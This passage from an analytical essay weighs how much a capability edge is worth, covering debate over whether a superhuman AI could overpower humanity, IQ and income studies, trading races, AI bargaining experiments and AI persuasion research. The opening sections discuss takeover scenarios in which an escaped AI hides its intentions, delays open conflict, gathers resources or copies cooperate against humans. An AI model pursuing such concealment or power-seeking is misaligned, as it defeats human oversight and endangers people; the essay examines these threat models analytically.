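titotal wrote the essay in reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, and had argued that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal's answer is that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they would have all the world's armies, while the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. titotal concludes that some gaps in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. It might follow that a weaker AI under human control could defeat a more intelligent one that had escaped.

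titotal concedes that chess cannot tell us how large the gap would have to be. An extra queen is a 30% lead in material, but 30% more people would not be nearly enough, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favor the more intelligent side.

Critics in the comments build on that concession. Extra intelligence is useless in tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, but it keeps helping for much longer in chess, which offers many more options. The world offers far more options than chess, and one critic suggests that humans handle it about as well as a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. If so, Kaufman's observation counts against titotal's argument, because an extra knight is worth almost nothing to a small child. Another commenter doubts that governments could make good use of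 what they have, since leaders owe favors to factions and spend much of their effort on staying in power.

The critics' real-world example is less convincing. They say the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models. As another reader replied, China had not put all its money into the attempt, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have done.

The critics' better argument is that an AI could gain resources by earning money, recruiting people or running more copies of itself, while a chess player can gain pieces only by promoting pawns. A side that doubles its resources relative to its rival's every year makes up a thousandfold deficit in ten years. The AI could also hide its intentions and delay open conflict until it was ready. A handicap game excludes these possibilities by fixing the starting material and when the contest begins. Defenders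 of titotal's view can answer that growth takes time, during which people may notice and respond. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how soon people would detect a hostile AI and how fast it could grow, neither of which can be determined from chess games.

The Leela results weaken confident predictions that a particular lead would be enough for the weaker side to win. For decades chess players took it for granted that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. But Leela's developers had two years and more than a million games in which to refine the odds programs. An AI attempting to take over the world would have no such record of earlier attempts to learn from.

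*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could win a struggle for control of the future while remaining worse than people at some tasks, just as Stockfish beats every human despite misjudging some positions. In one such position, White has extra pieces but no way to make progress. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

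This is persuasive as long as the weaker side can't steer the contest into situations the stronger side handles badly. In ordinary chess it rarely can. Stockfish's developers keep a change only if it does well in games between versions of the program, and a commenter notes that recognising these blocked positions has not won enough games to justify the added complexity. A handicap makes steering easier, as Smerdon showed by blocking the position against Komodo. But Leela now does much the same to humans when it plays without its queen, often playing for a closed position in which they can't find a way to use their extra material.

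## Measuring an edge by what it gains

Win rates and handicaps both need an opponent, but we can measure absolute payoff even for someone working alone. To find how much an edge adds to that payoff, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the edge, which nobody observes. The result also depends on the unit, whose gain we count, and the period we choose.

### How the choices change the answer

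Suppose a farmer who usually harvests 100 tonnes of wheat works out a better crop rotation. The next year the farmer harvests 125 tonnes and sells them at $200 a tonne.

The gain from an edge could be measured in output, income or territory. A farm that increases its output and income without adding land gains no territory. An army can gain territory but lose income if it conquers land that costs more to hold than it produces.

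Suppose the weather was unusually good, and neighbours who kept the old rotation harvested 110 tonnes each instead of their usual 100. The farmer would probably have harvested 110 tonnes too, so the rotation added only 15 tonnes, worth $3,000. Using the previous harvest as the baseline would overstate the gain as 25 tonnes.

By the fifth year, 50 neighbours with similar farms have copied the rotation, and the extra wheat has pushed the price down to $170 a tonne. The weather is as good as in the first year.

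| Whose gain, and when | Compared with | Output | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer, first year | Nobody having the rotation | +15 tonnes | +$3,000 |
| The farmer, fifth year | Nobody having the rotation | +15 tonnes | −$750 |
| The farmer, fifth year | Only the neighbours having it | +15 tonnes | +$2,550 |
| All 51 farms, fifth year | Nobody having the rotation | +765 tonnes | −$38,250 |

By the fifth year, the farmer earns less than if nobody had discovered the rotation, but more than if only the neighbours were using it. Most of the benefit has gone to wheat buyers, who now pay 15% less.

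An AI's edge depends just as much on the baseline, and could be enormous over unaided people but small over people with good tools. Grace points out that an AI system making art in 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of late 2022, who also had AI tools.

We also have to measure the edge separately from the gain, or the reasoning becomes circular. If we infer people's intelligence from their power, we will inevitably find that intelligence brings power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into this problem in conversation in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and realised that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

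IQ tests avoid this circularity because they score people on puzzles and questions, often years before their earnings peak. Studies of IQ and income are therefore the most direct evidence of what an intellectual edge is worth to the person who has it, at least within the human range.

### What are thirty IQ points worth?

Grace cites an income gap as evidence that cognitive ability is not a large factor in success. People with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2%, apparently earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

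The figure almost certainly comes from a study by Jay Zagorsky, an economist then at Ohio State University. The university's press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), gives the same range. Zagorsky used data on 7,403 Americans who took a military aptitude test when they were young and reported their finances in 2004. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, and multiplying by thirty gives Grace's range. The abstract of the published paper, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), gives a slightly higher minimum of $234 a point, which would raise the lower end of Grace's range to about $7,000.

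These figures are in 2004 dollars. US consumer prices rose by more than half between 2004 and 2022, when Grace was writing, so the same gap would be roughly $9,000 to $29,000 in 2022 dollars.

The size of the payoff in this study also depends on whether it is measured in income or wealth. Income rose with IQ, but Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth. According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than those with an IQ of 110. Zagorsky suggested that people with high IQs might be saving less of what they earn, but could not confirm this from the data.

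A Macmillan textbook caption gives the correlation between intelligence scores and income in Zagorsky's data as 0.30, which is moderate. If both followed a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 would earn more than someone with an IQ of 100 about two times in three, which is about how often the better team wins a single NBA game.

Percentages are easier than dollar amounts to compare across countries and decades. In *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, Grosse and Zhou (2021) reviewed studies from several rich countries and found estimates of 0.5% to 2.5% higher earnings per IQ point, of which they preferred 1.4%. Compounded over thirty points, 1.4% would give about 50% more income, the lowest estimate 16%, and the highest more than 100%.

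| People studied | Age when earning | Higher earnings per IQ point |
|---|---|---|
| Male high-school graduates, Wisconsin | 35 | 0.75% |
| The same men | 53 | 1.4% |
| US national sample | 30 | 1.3% |
| The same sample | 40 | 1.8% |
| The same sample | 50 | 2.2% |
| Swedish men and women | 20–65 | 1.3% |

In both American samples, the return grows with age, so a study that stops at 35 will miss much of it. Grosse and Zhou value one IQ point at $10,600 to $13,100 over a working life, in 2016 dollars, discounting future earnings by 3% a year. Including unpaid work, such as childcare and housework, would raise the value to between $16,800 and $20,400 if intelligence helps there as much as it does in paid jobs.

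Some of the spread comes from disagreement about the baseline. To estimate what thirty IQ points add to someone's income, we have to imagine the same person without those points, and it is not obvious what else should stay the same. Family background clearly should, since children of prosperous parents may both score higher and earn more for other reasons. When researchers controlled for it in the Wisconsin data, the return at 35 fell from 0.75% to 0.58%.

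Schooling is harder to adjust for. High scorers get more education, and education raises pay. One study in the review estimated that 72% of the return came through this route. If researchers compare only people with the same schooling, they remove much of the benefit of intelligence. But schooling also raises test scores, so if they ignore it, they may credit intelligence with some of the effects of a good school. No statistical adjustment fully separates the effects of intelligence from those of schooling.

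Grosse and Zhou warn that analysts can choose a high or low estimate to suit the policy they prefer, and say this has already happened in disputes over environmental regulation. People arguing about AI can do the same, because the evidence on the same thirty points can reasonably be read as "$6,000 a year", which sounds trivial, or "half as much again", which sounds substantial.

### Do top earners stop getting smarter?

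An average return could hide a ceiling above which extra intelligence brings no more pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seemed to find one. The study compared the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of around 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

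The University of Amsterdam (2023) reported that one of the researchers suggested luck and social background probably play a large part at the top. It also noted that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

The pattern does not hold in neighbouring Finland and Norway. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. In both countries, average ability rose fastest at the very top of the earnings scale. The highest-earning 1% scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

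Terviö's earlier draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), compares Finland with Sweden. The lines relating ability to earnings are almost identical in the two countries below the top tenth of earners. Within the top tenth, the Swedish line flattens and the Finnish line gets steeper. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. In Sweden, the share in the highest band fell steeply among the top 3% of earners.

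Terviö could not explain the difference. The Swedish figures might omit income that business owners take as capital gains, but excluding business income from the Finnish figures changed little. Future top earners in Sweden might also have taken the test less seriously. Swedish men took it before military service, including some who never served, while Finnish men took it in their first weeks as conscripts. The dispute rests on data from different countries, and nobody in it has shown that the Swedish calculation is wrong.

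Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it does not show that extra intelligence stops raising income. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by income and compared the groups' intelligence. To measure the payoff from an edge, we have to group people by intelligence and compare their incomes, which can give a different result. Suppose every IQ point raises pay by 1.4%, and then some people of average ability inherit highly paid jobs in family firms. The average score among top earners falls, but an extra IQ point still raises everyone else's pay by 1.4%.

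When Terviö sorted Finnish men by test score, average earnings rose across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. Grosse and Zhou describe a separate Swedish analysis, also sorted by score, in which the return was largest among the lowest scorers and about the same for everyone else, with no sign of a ceiling. The Swedish plateau is therefore better evidence about how people reach the highest-paid jobs than about what intelligence is worth.

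The Finnish army also tests traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead, and earnings rise with these scores much as they do with intelligence scores. The two kinds of scores are correlated, so some of the apparent return to intelligence may be a return to personality.

### Why income can understate the return

Income measures what the holder of an edge keeps, which may be much less than what the edge produces. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Judged by his income, Trevithick's intelligence was worth very little, although Britain gained enormously from engines like his.

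Trevithick's case was extreme, but most of the value of inventions generally goes to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century. Competitors copy an invention, the price falls and customers get the rest, as they did with the farmer's wheat. If that estimate is even roughly right, measuring an edge in inventing by the inventor's income leaves out nearly all of the return.

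People with high test scores are also much more likely to become inventors. Terviö cites research on Finnish patents that found about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. So the people with the largest edge are especially likely to do work that raises other people's incomes.

But income can also overstate the return. If two people apply for one job and the more intelligent one gets it, the winner's higher salary comes at the loser's expense. The employer gains only the difference in how well the two would have done the job. Some of the 1.4% per point must come from contests like this, and that part would cancel out if everyone became more intelligent at once.

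The problem arises whenever economists add up individual returns. Grosse and Zhou describe an earlier estimate of what the United States gained when children's exposure to lead fell between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The decline raised the average IQ of each year's births by an estimated 2.2 to 4.7 points, and the calculation put the extra lifetime earnings of four million children at $110 billion or more. The calculation assumes that an IQ gain shared by everyone raises each person's earnings as much as the same gain would if only one person had it. The true figure could be lower because people compete for the same jobs, or higher because they benefit from one another's ideas.

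### Individual and national IQ

Patel argues that the main effect of intelligence is to benefit other people. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel writes that a person's IQ only modestly predicts their earnings, while a country's average IQ predicts its success much better, because more intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can build more complicated things. Trevithick, for example, died poor, although his country built a global empire with many people like him.

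The claim about individuals is consistent with the evidence above, including the correlation of 0.30 in Zagorsky's data. The claim about nations is less secure. In *IQ in the Production Function* (2010), Jones and Joel Schneider found that immigrants to the United States earned about 1% more for each extra point in the average IQ of their home country, which is close to the usual return for individuals. They calculated that this direct effect on workers' productivity could explain about a sixth of the inequality in income between countries. The relationship between national IQ and national income is stronger than this effect alone would produce, and Jones attributes much of the difference to the benefits of having intelligent compatriots.

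Critics offer two other explanations. One is that the relationship runs partly the other way, since rich countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which raise test scores. Average scores rose by around three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for inherited differences to be the cause. The other is that the data are poor, because many national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they estimated an average of about 80, whereas the average in the most widely used dataset was below 70.

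Jones's contrast is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the size of the national effect is very uncertain. The contrast also gives little support to Patel's historical example. There were no IQ tests in 1800, so we don't know whether Britain had more people as able as Trevithick than France did, or merely gave them more coal, capital and customers.

The argument that individuals capture little of what they create does not depend on national IQ, and neither does Patel's main conclusion, which is about where power comes from. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, Patel argues, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Patel therefore expects automated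 firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

### A larger slice of the same technology

Grace argues that one person's extra intelligence should gain them so little because people are powerful mainly through sharing their discoveries and accumulating them over generations. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantages came from other people's intelligence.

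Everyone in a society draws on the same stock of technology. Someone twice as intelligent as anybody else earns a higher income and can buy more of what is already for sale, but does not get phones or medicines that are twice as good. Each person adds almost nothing to the stock, so someone who adds twice as much still adds very little.

The argument fits the income data well, since a premium of 50% for thirty IQ points is a larger slice in this sense. It also fits how the effects of ability have changed over time. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* finds no clear evidence that ability has had a growing effect on people's education, jobs and incomes since the Second World War. The stock of technology has grown enormously since then, but intelligent people do not seem to get a much larger share of it than they used to.

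Grace applies this to AI. Technology comes from whole societies, so an AI somewhat more intelligent than a human would not soon have better technology than humanity has, though people often imagine it would. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, joined them, but his arrival did not reduce the remaining work to a few hours. An AI slightly better than one person would fall short of that workforce by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

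Such an AI would also have little reason to build up a private stock of inventions, just as a household has little reason to today. Its human owners would normally sell its work and keep the proceeds. An AI without wages, property or legal rights might not even get the larger share that a clever person gets.

Grace acknowledges limits to the argument. AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing existing human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. And in some tasks a society can do no more than its best member. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, all of them together may still be unable to solve a ten. The first AI that can do so would then have overtaken humanity by being only a little better than its best mathematician. The shared-technology argument is therefore stronger for tasks like building a weapon,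 where many people's small contributions add up, than for tasks where one insight is enough.

In a 2022 reply to Grace's essay, the AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, so the limits of the early ones are reassuring only temporarily. They did not try to show that a slightly superhuman AI would be dangerous. People will want AI to do very hard things, such as preventing all diseases, and competition will make other tasks harder over time. For example, an AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election will no longer be good enough once the other party has one too.

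Even if this reply is right, a small edge may bring only a larger slice, so the dispute is now about much larger edges. The reply's weakness is that the capability needed to take over may also rise. In the discussion that followed, one reader compared AI systems to soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful than a soldier of five hundred years ago, when 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, but one soldier still can't take over a country because everyone else's soldiers have better weapons too. People might similarly use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check.

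Jenner answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people could learn to deal with it. He also thought that AI systems might eventually cooperate against humans, or that humans might nominally own the whole economy while finding it increasingly hard to get what they wanted. The soldier comparison depends on the weapons being spread among many rivals who do not trust one another. It would fail if most AI systems were on the same side.

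### Can we extrapolate from human differences?

Another objection to the income evidence is that people differ very little in intelligence. If the most and least intelligent humans are close together on the full scale of possible minds, we may learn little from their incomes about an AI far above all of them.

Grace rejects this objection, using chess as a counterexample. The best human players are about 2000 Elo points above the worst, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random is perhaps 400 to 2800 points. Computers reached amateur standard in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. If the human range were tiny, they should have crossed it quickly.

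This shows that humans differ a lot in chess skill, but not how much better than humans a player could be or what such a player could gain. The best programs are now far stronger than any human champion, and nobody could have predicted what they are worth by studying grandmasters' incomes.

IQ is even less suitable for extrapolation. The scale ranks a person against other people, with 15 points to each standard deviation. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. A much higher score has no clear meaning, so we cannot use the 1.4% return per point to work out what a superintelligence would earn. The human evidence shows that small edges usually bring modest incomes, but it gives no reliable estimate for very large edges. People who expect superintelligence to have limited power therefore need other evidence, as do people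 who expect it to take over.

The studies are also about individuals, whereas an AI could act as many. A reader of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a system that had a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people, all working towards the same goals. Such a group could keep some of the benefits that human inventors pass on to others, because one copy's discovery would immediately help the rest.

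How much value a company running a million copies kept would still depend on what it did with its discoveries. Nordhaus's 2.2% covers firms as well as lone inventors, and the company would give away most of the value of its inventions if it sold them in a competitive market. If it used them only for itself, it would lose the income from selling them, but its rivals would find it harder to catch up.

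## When the two measures disagree

A gamble can lose money on average even if it almost always beats a rival, and it can make money on average even if it almost always loses to that rival. Suppose the rival has one unit of money and keeps it. Each gamble below costs one unit, and whoever finishes with more money wins.

| | Pays with 99% probability | Pays with 1% probability | Chance of beating the rival | Average result |
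|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble A** | 1.01 | 0 | 99% | 0.9999 |
| **Gamble B** | 0.99 | 10 | 1% | 1.0801 |

Gamble A pays an average of 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 units, slightly less than it costs. Gamble B pays an average of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.0801 units, a profit of about 8%. Someone who wants the best chance of finishing ahead should choose A, even though B makes more money on average.

A high win probability limits the average loss if players cannot go into debt. A player who finishes with more than one unit 99% of the time, and never with less than zero, must average more than 0.99 units. If players can borrow, the average loss has no such limit. A bet that gains 0.01 units 99% of the time and loses 100 units the rest of the time wins as often as A but loses about one unit on average.

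A high average payoff does not imply a high probability of winning. If B's rare prize were a million units instead of ten, B's average payoff would be about 10,000, but B would still lose to the rival 99 times in 100.

The two measures agree again when play is repeated. Over 100 plays, with a fresh unit for each, A finishes ahead only if it never fails, which has a 37% probability. B finishes ahead if the prize comes up at least once, which has a 63% probability.

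### What if the rival gambles too?

Gamble A's 99% also depends on the rival doing nothing. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, first published in 1980), Bell and Cover consider two investors who each start with one unit, choose from the same stocks, and care only about finishing with more than the other.

Stanford University's *Portfolio Theory* summarises their solution as a randomised version of the log-optimal portfolio, which is the mix of stocks with the highest average logarithm of final wealth. This mix also makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Unlike gamble A, it never risks everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and any chance of ending with nothing would make the average minus infinity too.

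An investor randomises by first swapping their one unit for an amount between zero and two, with every amount equally likely. The swap costs nothing on average, but it stops a rival from aiming to finish just ahead. A rival holding *w* units, where *w* is no more than two, beats the random amount with probability *w*/2. A rival who averages one unit therefore cannot win more than half the time, however they gamble.

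Against this opponent, gamble A wins 49.995% of the time and gamble B wins 50.005%. The same gambles won 99% and 1% of the time against an opponent who stood still, so a win probability can depend as much on the opponent as on the strategy.

Bell and Cover's result also means that investors who care only about beating a rival should still choose their stocks for growth. Strategies designed to win by a narrow margin gain nothing against an opponent who randomises properly. But the result assumes that both sides start with the same wealth and can choose from the same investments, which is rarely true of real rivals.

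### Narrow wins in Go and high-speed trading

In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. DeepMind trained AlphaGo only to win. It beat Ke Jie 3–0, but won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Anyone who saw only that margin might have thought the players were nearly equal.

A program trained only to win will choose a move with a 99.9% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 99% chance of winning by twenty points. Its final margin is therefore a poor measure of how much stronger it is than its opponent.

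KataGo, which David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), plays mainly to win but also gives some weight to points, with each extra point counting less as the margin grows. Which kind of program is better depends on the stakes. In a tournament, the winner gets the same prize whatever the margin, but if the players had bet $10 a point, AlphaGo's half-point win would have earned $5.

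The stakes in each race between high-speed trading firms are tiny. When news changes a share's value, firms can briefly trade at the old price, and the fastest one gets the trade. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary price data, these records include failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners.

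Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80% of them, but the average race was worth only about £2. Across 100 shares and an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, that makes about 50,000 races, worth about £100,000 in total. The researchers estimated that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

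The same six firms also accounted for more than 80% of the losses, because they were mostly racing one another. Their large share of the wins shows that they dominate the business, but not that any of them usually beats the other five. If all six became a microsecond faster, some firm would still win each race and the prizes would be about the same, but each would have paid for new equipment.

### Small differences in talent and large differences in pay

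A small edge can also bring a large payoff when it applies at a large scale. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how this works for performers. Most listeners would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones, and a recording lets one singer reach millions of people at little extra cost. The best singer can therefore earn far more than the second best while being only slightly better.

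Much of the singer's payoff comes at the expense of other singers. If the best singer retired, listeners would buy recordings by the second best and enjoy them almost as much. Being slightly better earns the singer a fortune but adds only a little to the audience's enjoyment.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier found a similar pattern among chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). They ranked executives by talent and estimated that a company would be worth only 0.016% more if it replaced number 250 with number one. In the same calculation, number one earned more than six times as much as number 250. For a company worth $25 billion, 0.016% is $4 million, so a small percentage gain can justify a lot of extra pay.

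The edge would barely show in a record of wins. Suppose these two executives run identical companies whose values typically rise or fall by 25% a year, independently of each other. The company with the better executive would outperform the other in about 50.02% of years.

Gabaix and Landier assumed that companies pay for talent, and inferred differences in talent from pay and company size. Their figures show that small differences in talent could explain large differences in pay, but not that they do. Someone who thinks top executives owe their pay to luck or friendly boards could accept the same data.

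Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a similar argument about AI developers in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They suggest that when AI models compete directly in a zero-sum contest, the developer of the leading model may earn outsized rewards from a small lead. Their examples are trading, law and entertainment.

They expect such leads to last even as AI gets cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let small developers do what only large ones could afford before. But large developers can use the same savings to train better models and stay ahead.

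Pilz and colleagues expect leads to shrink where performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little to gain from having the best one. This reasoning holds when the reward depends on how well the program does the job, but not when the reward goes to whoever comes first, as in the trading races, where a lead of a few millionths of a second is enough to win.

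### Stronger and weaker models bargaining

Once a buyer and a seller have decided to trade, haggling over the price is a zero-sum contest. Several experiments have measured how much a better AI model gains for its user in such contests.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had models haggle over real products ranging from electronics to houses. The buyer's model had a budget, and the seller's model knew the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing had reached a deal. Relative to the prices the strong model reached when it bargained with itself, weak buyers paid the strong seller 1–2% more, and weak sellers received 7–14% less from the strong buyer.

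The second figure is the fall in the sale price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit must therefore be larger. If a seller pays $80 for something and normally sells it for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, which closed plenty of sales but made very little profit. Someone who scored sellers only by price, or only by how often they reached a deal, would not have chosen the most profitable one.

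Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees each had a Claude model buy and sell real belongings for them, with a budget of $100. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the trades from one of them. In two versions, it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

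On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

With about five deals per person, the better prices were worth roughly $14 to each Opus user over the whole market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance alone could easily produce. Opus's advantage was too small to detect in users' preferences, although it was clear in the prices.

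*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a more complicated contest, in which a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity as well as a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. A well-chosen quantity raises the total profit, so the two sides share an interest in a good contract, but they also compete over how to divide the profit.

The table shows the buyer's share of the profit when two OpenAI models, the stronger GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, bargained in every combination.

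| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses GPT-5-mini** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **Buyer uses GPT-5.2** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side does better with the stronger model, whichever model the other side has. A buyer who upgrades alone raises their share by about ten percentage points. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 37.9%, which is lower than before either side upgraded. Going back to the weaker model would reduce the buyer's share further, to 35.2%.

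GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger model earned more partly by holding out longer before agreeing.

A more capable model does not always gain more when the two models come from different companies. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the two sides together earned 98.7% of the maximum total profit, but when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27% of the profit on average. A company that tested Qwen3-Max by total profit would rate it very highly, but could lose a lot of money by using it to sell.

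The instructions affected the results even more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told each model how much value its side would lose with each round of delay. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the seller was the impatient side and about 26% when the buyer was. A company can tell its model how patient to be, so a good bargaining result may reflect better instructions rather than a more capable model.

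### When both sides improve

If both sides improve equally, they may produce more without either getting an advantage over the other. Suppose two firms always split their profit evenly, and better software raises the total from $91 to $99. Each firm gains $4, but neither has a larger share than before.

Those totals are close to what Liang and Xu found when each model bargained with a copy of itself. The weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the highest possible profit, and the strongest group 98.9%. The weakest group also accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Model strength accounted for most of the explained variation in total profit, but only 8% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided it.

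That overall figure doesn't show how results differed between companies. With OpenAI's models, the buyer's share was about 40% for the weakest, 42% for the middle one and 38% for the strongest. With Alibaba's, it rose from 53% to 91%. Switching both sides to the same stronger model therefore leaves their shares unchanged only if that model has improved equally at buying and selling.

The strongest models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. Once Liang and Xu discounted profits for delay, both groups achieved about 65% of the possible profit, so the strongest models' extra profit disappeared. But each round of delay reduced the remaining value for a side by 10% to 60%, depending on the setting, and Liang and Xu treat these reductions as a stress test. A round between two programs takes only seconds, so the real loss would usually be much smaller.

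### Is there headroom in persuasion?

The two measures also lead to different conclusions in a dispute about how persuasive AI can become. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people already perform close to the limit at many important tasks, because the rest of the outcome is unavoidably random. It gives forecasting and persuasion as examples, predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

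The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied that some error may be unavoidable but that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argued that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be. It also noted that the best human forecasters have improved within a generation, although it conceded that forecasting may be close to its limit.

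Neither side had a direct test of AI against expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since provided one. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

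The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, a lot of preparation. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
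|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's win probability depends heavily on what counts as a contest. When persuaders are compared by their average effects over many conversations, AI almost always wins. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 318 human persuaders, and none of the estimates was higher than AI's. They put the chance that a new persuader from any of the groups studied would beat AI at less than 0.1%.

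Single conversations are much less predictable. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 34% after talking to someone from the most successful group of humans. If AI and a human from that group each talked to one such opponent, only AI would succeed about 32% of the time, only the human would succeed about 18% of the time, and they would get the same result the other half of the time. With ties counting as half a win, as in chess, AI's score would be 57%.

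To measure the payoff in money, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3p compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by 6.6p. AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was only 14.7p per conversation. Because participants could give at most £1, the experiment could not show how much more AI would raise in a campaign for larger gifts.

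The effects also faded. In follow-ups five to ten months later, AI's lead in changing opinions had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. After about four and a half months, the researchers found no difference in new donations. Because AI was still ahead on opinions, a record of wins would have shown no change there, even though most of the payoff had gone.

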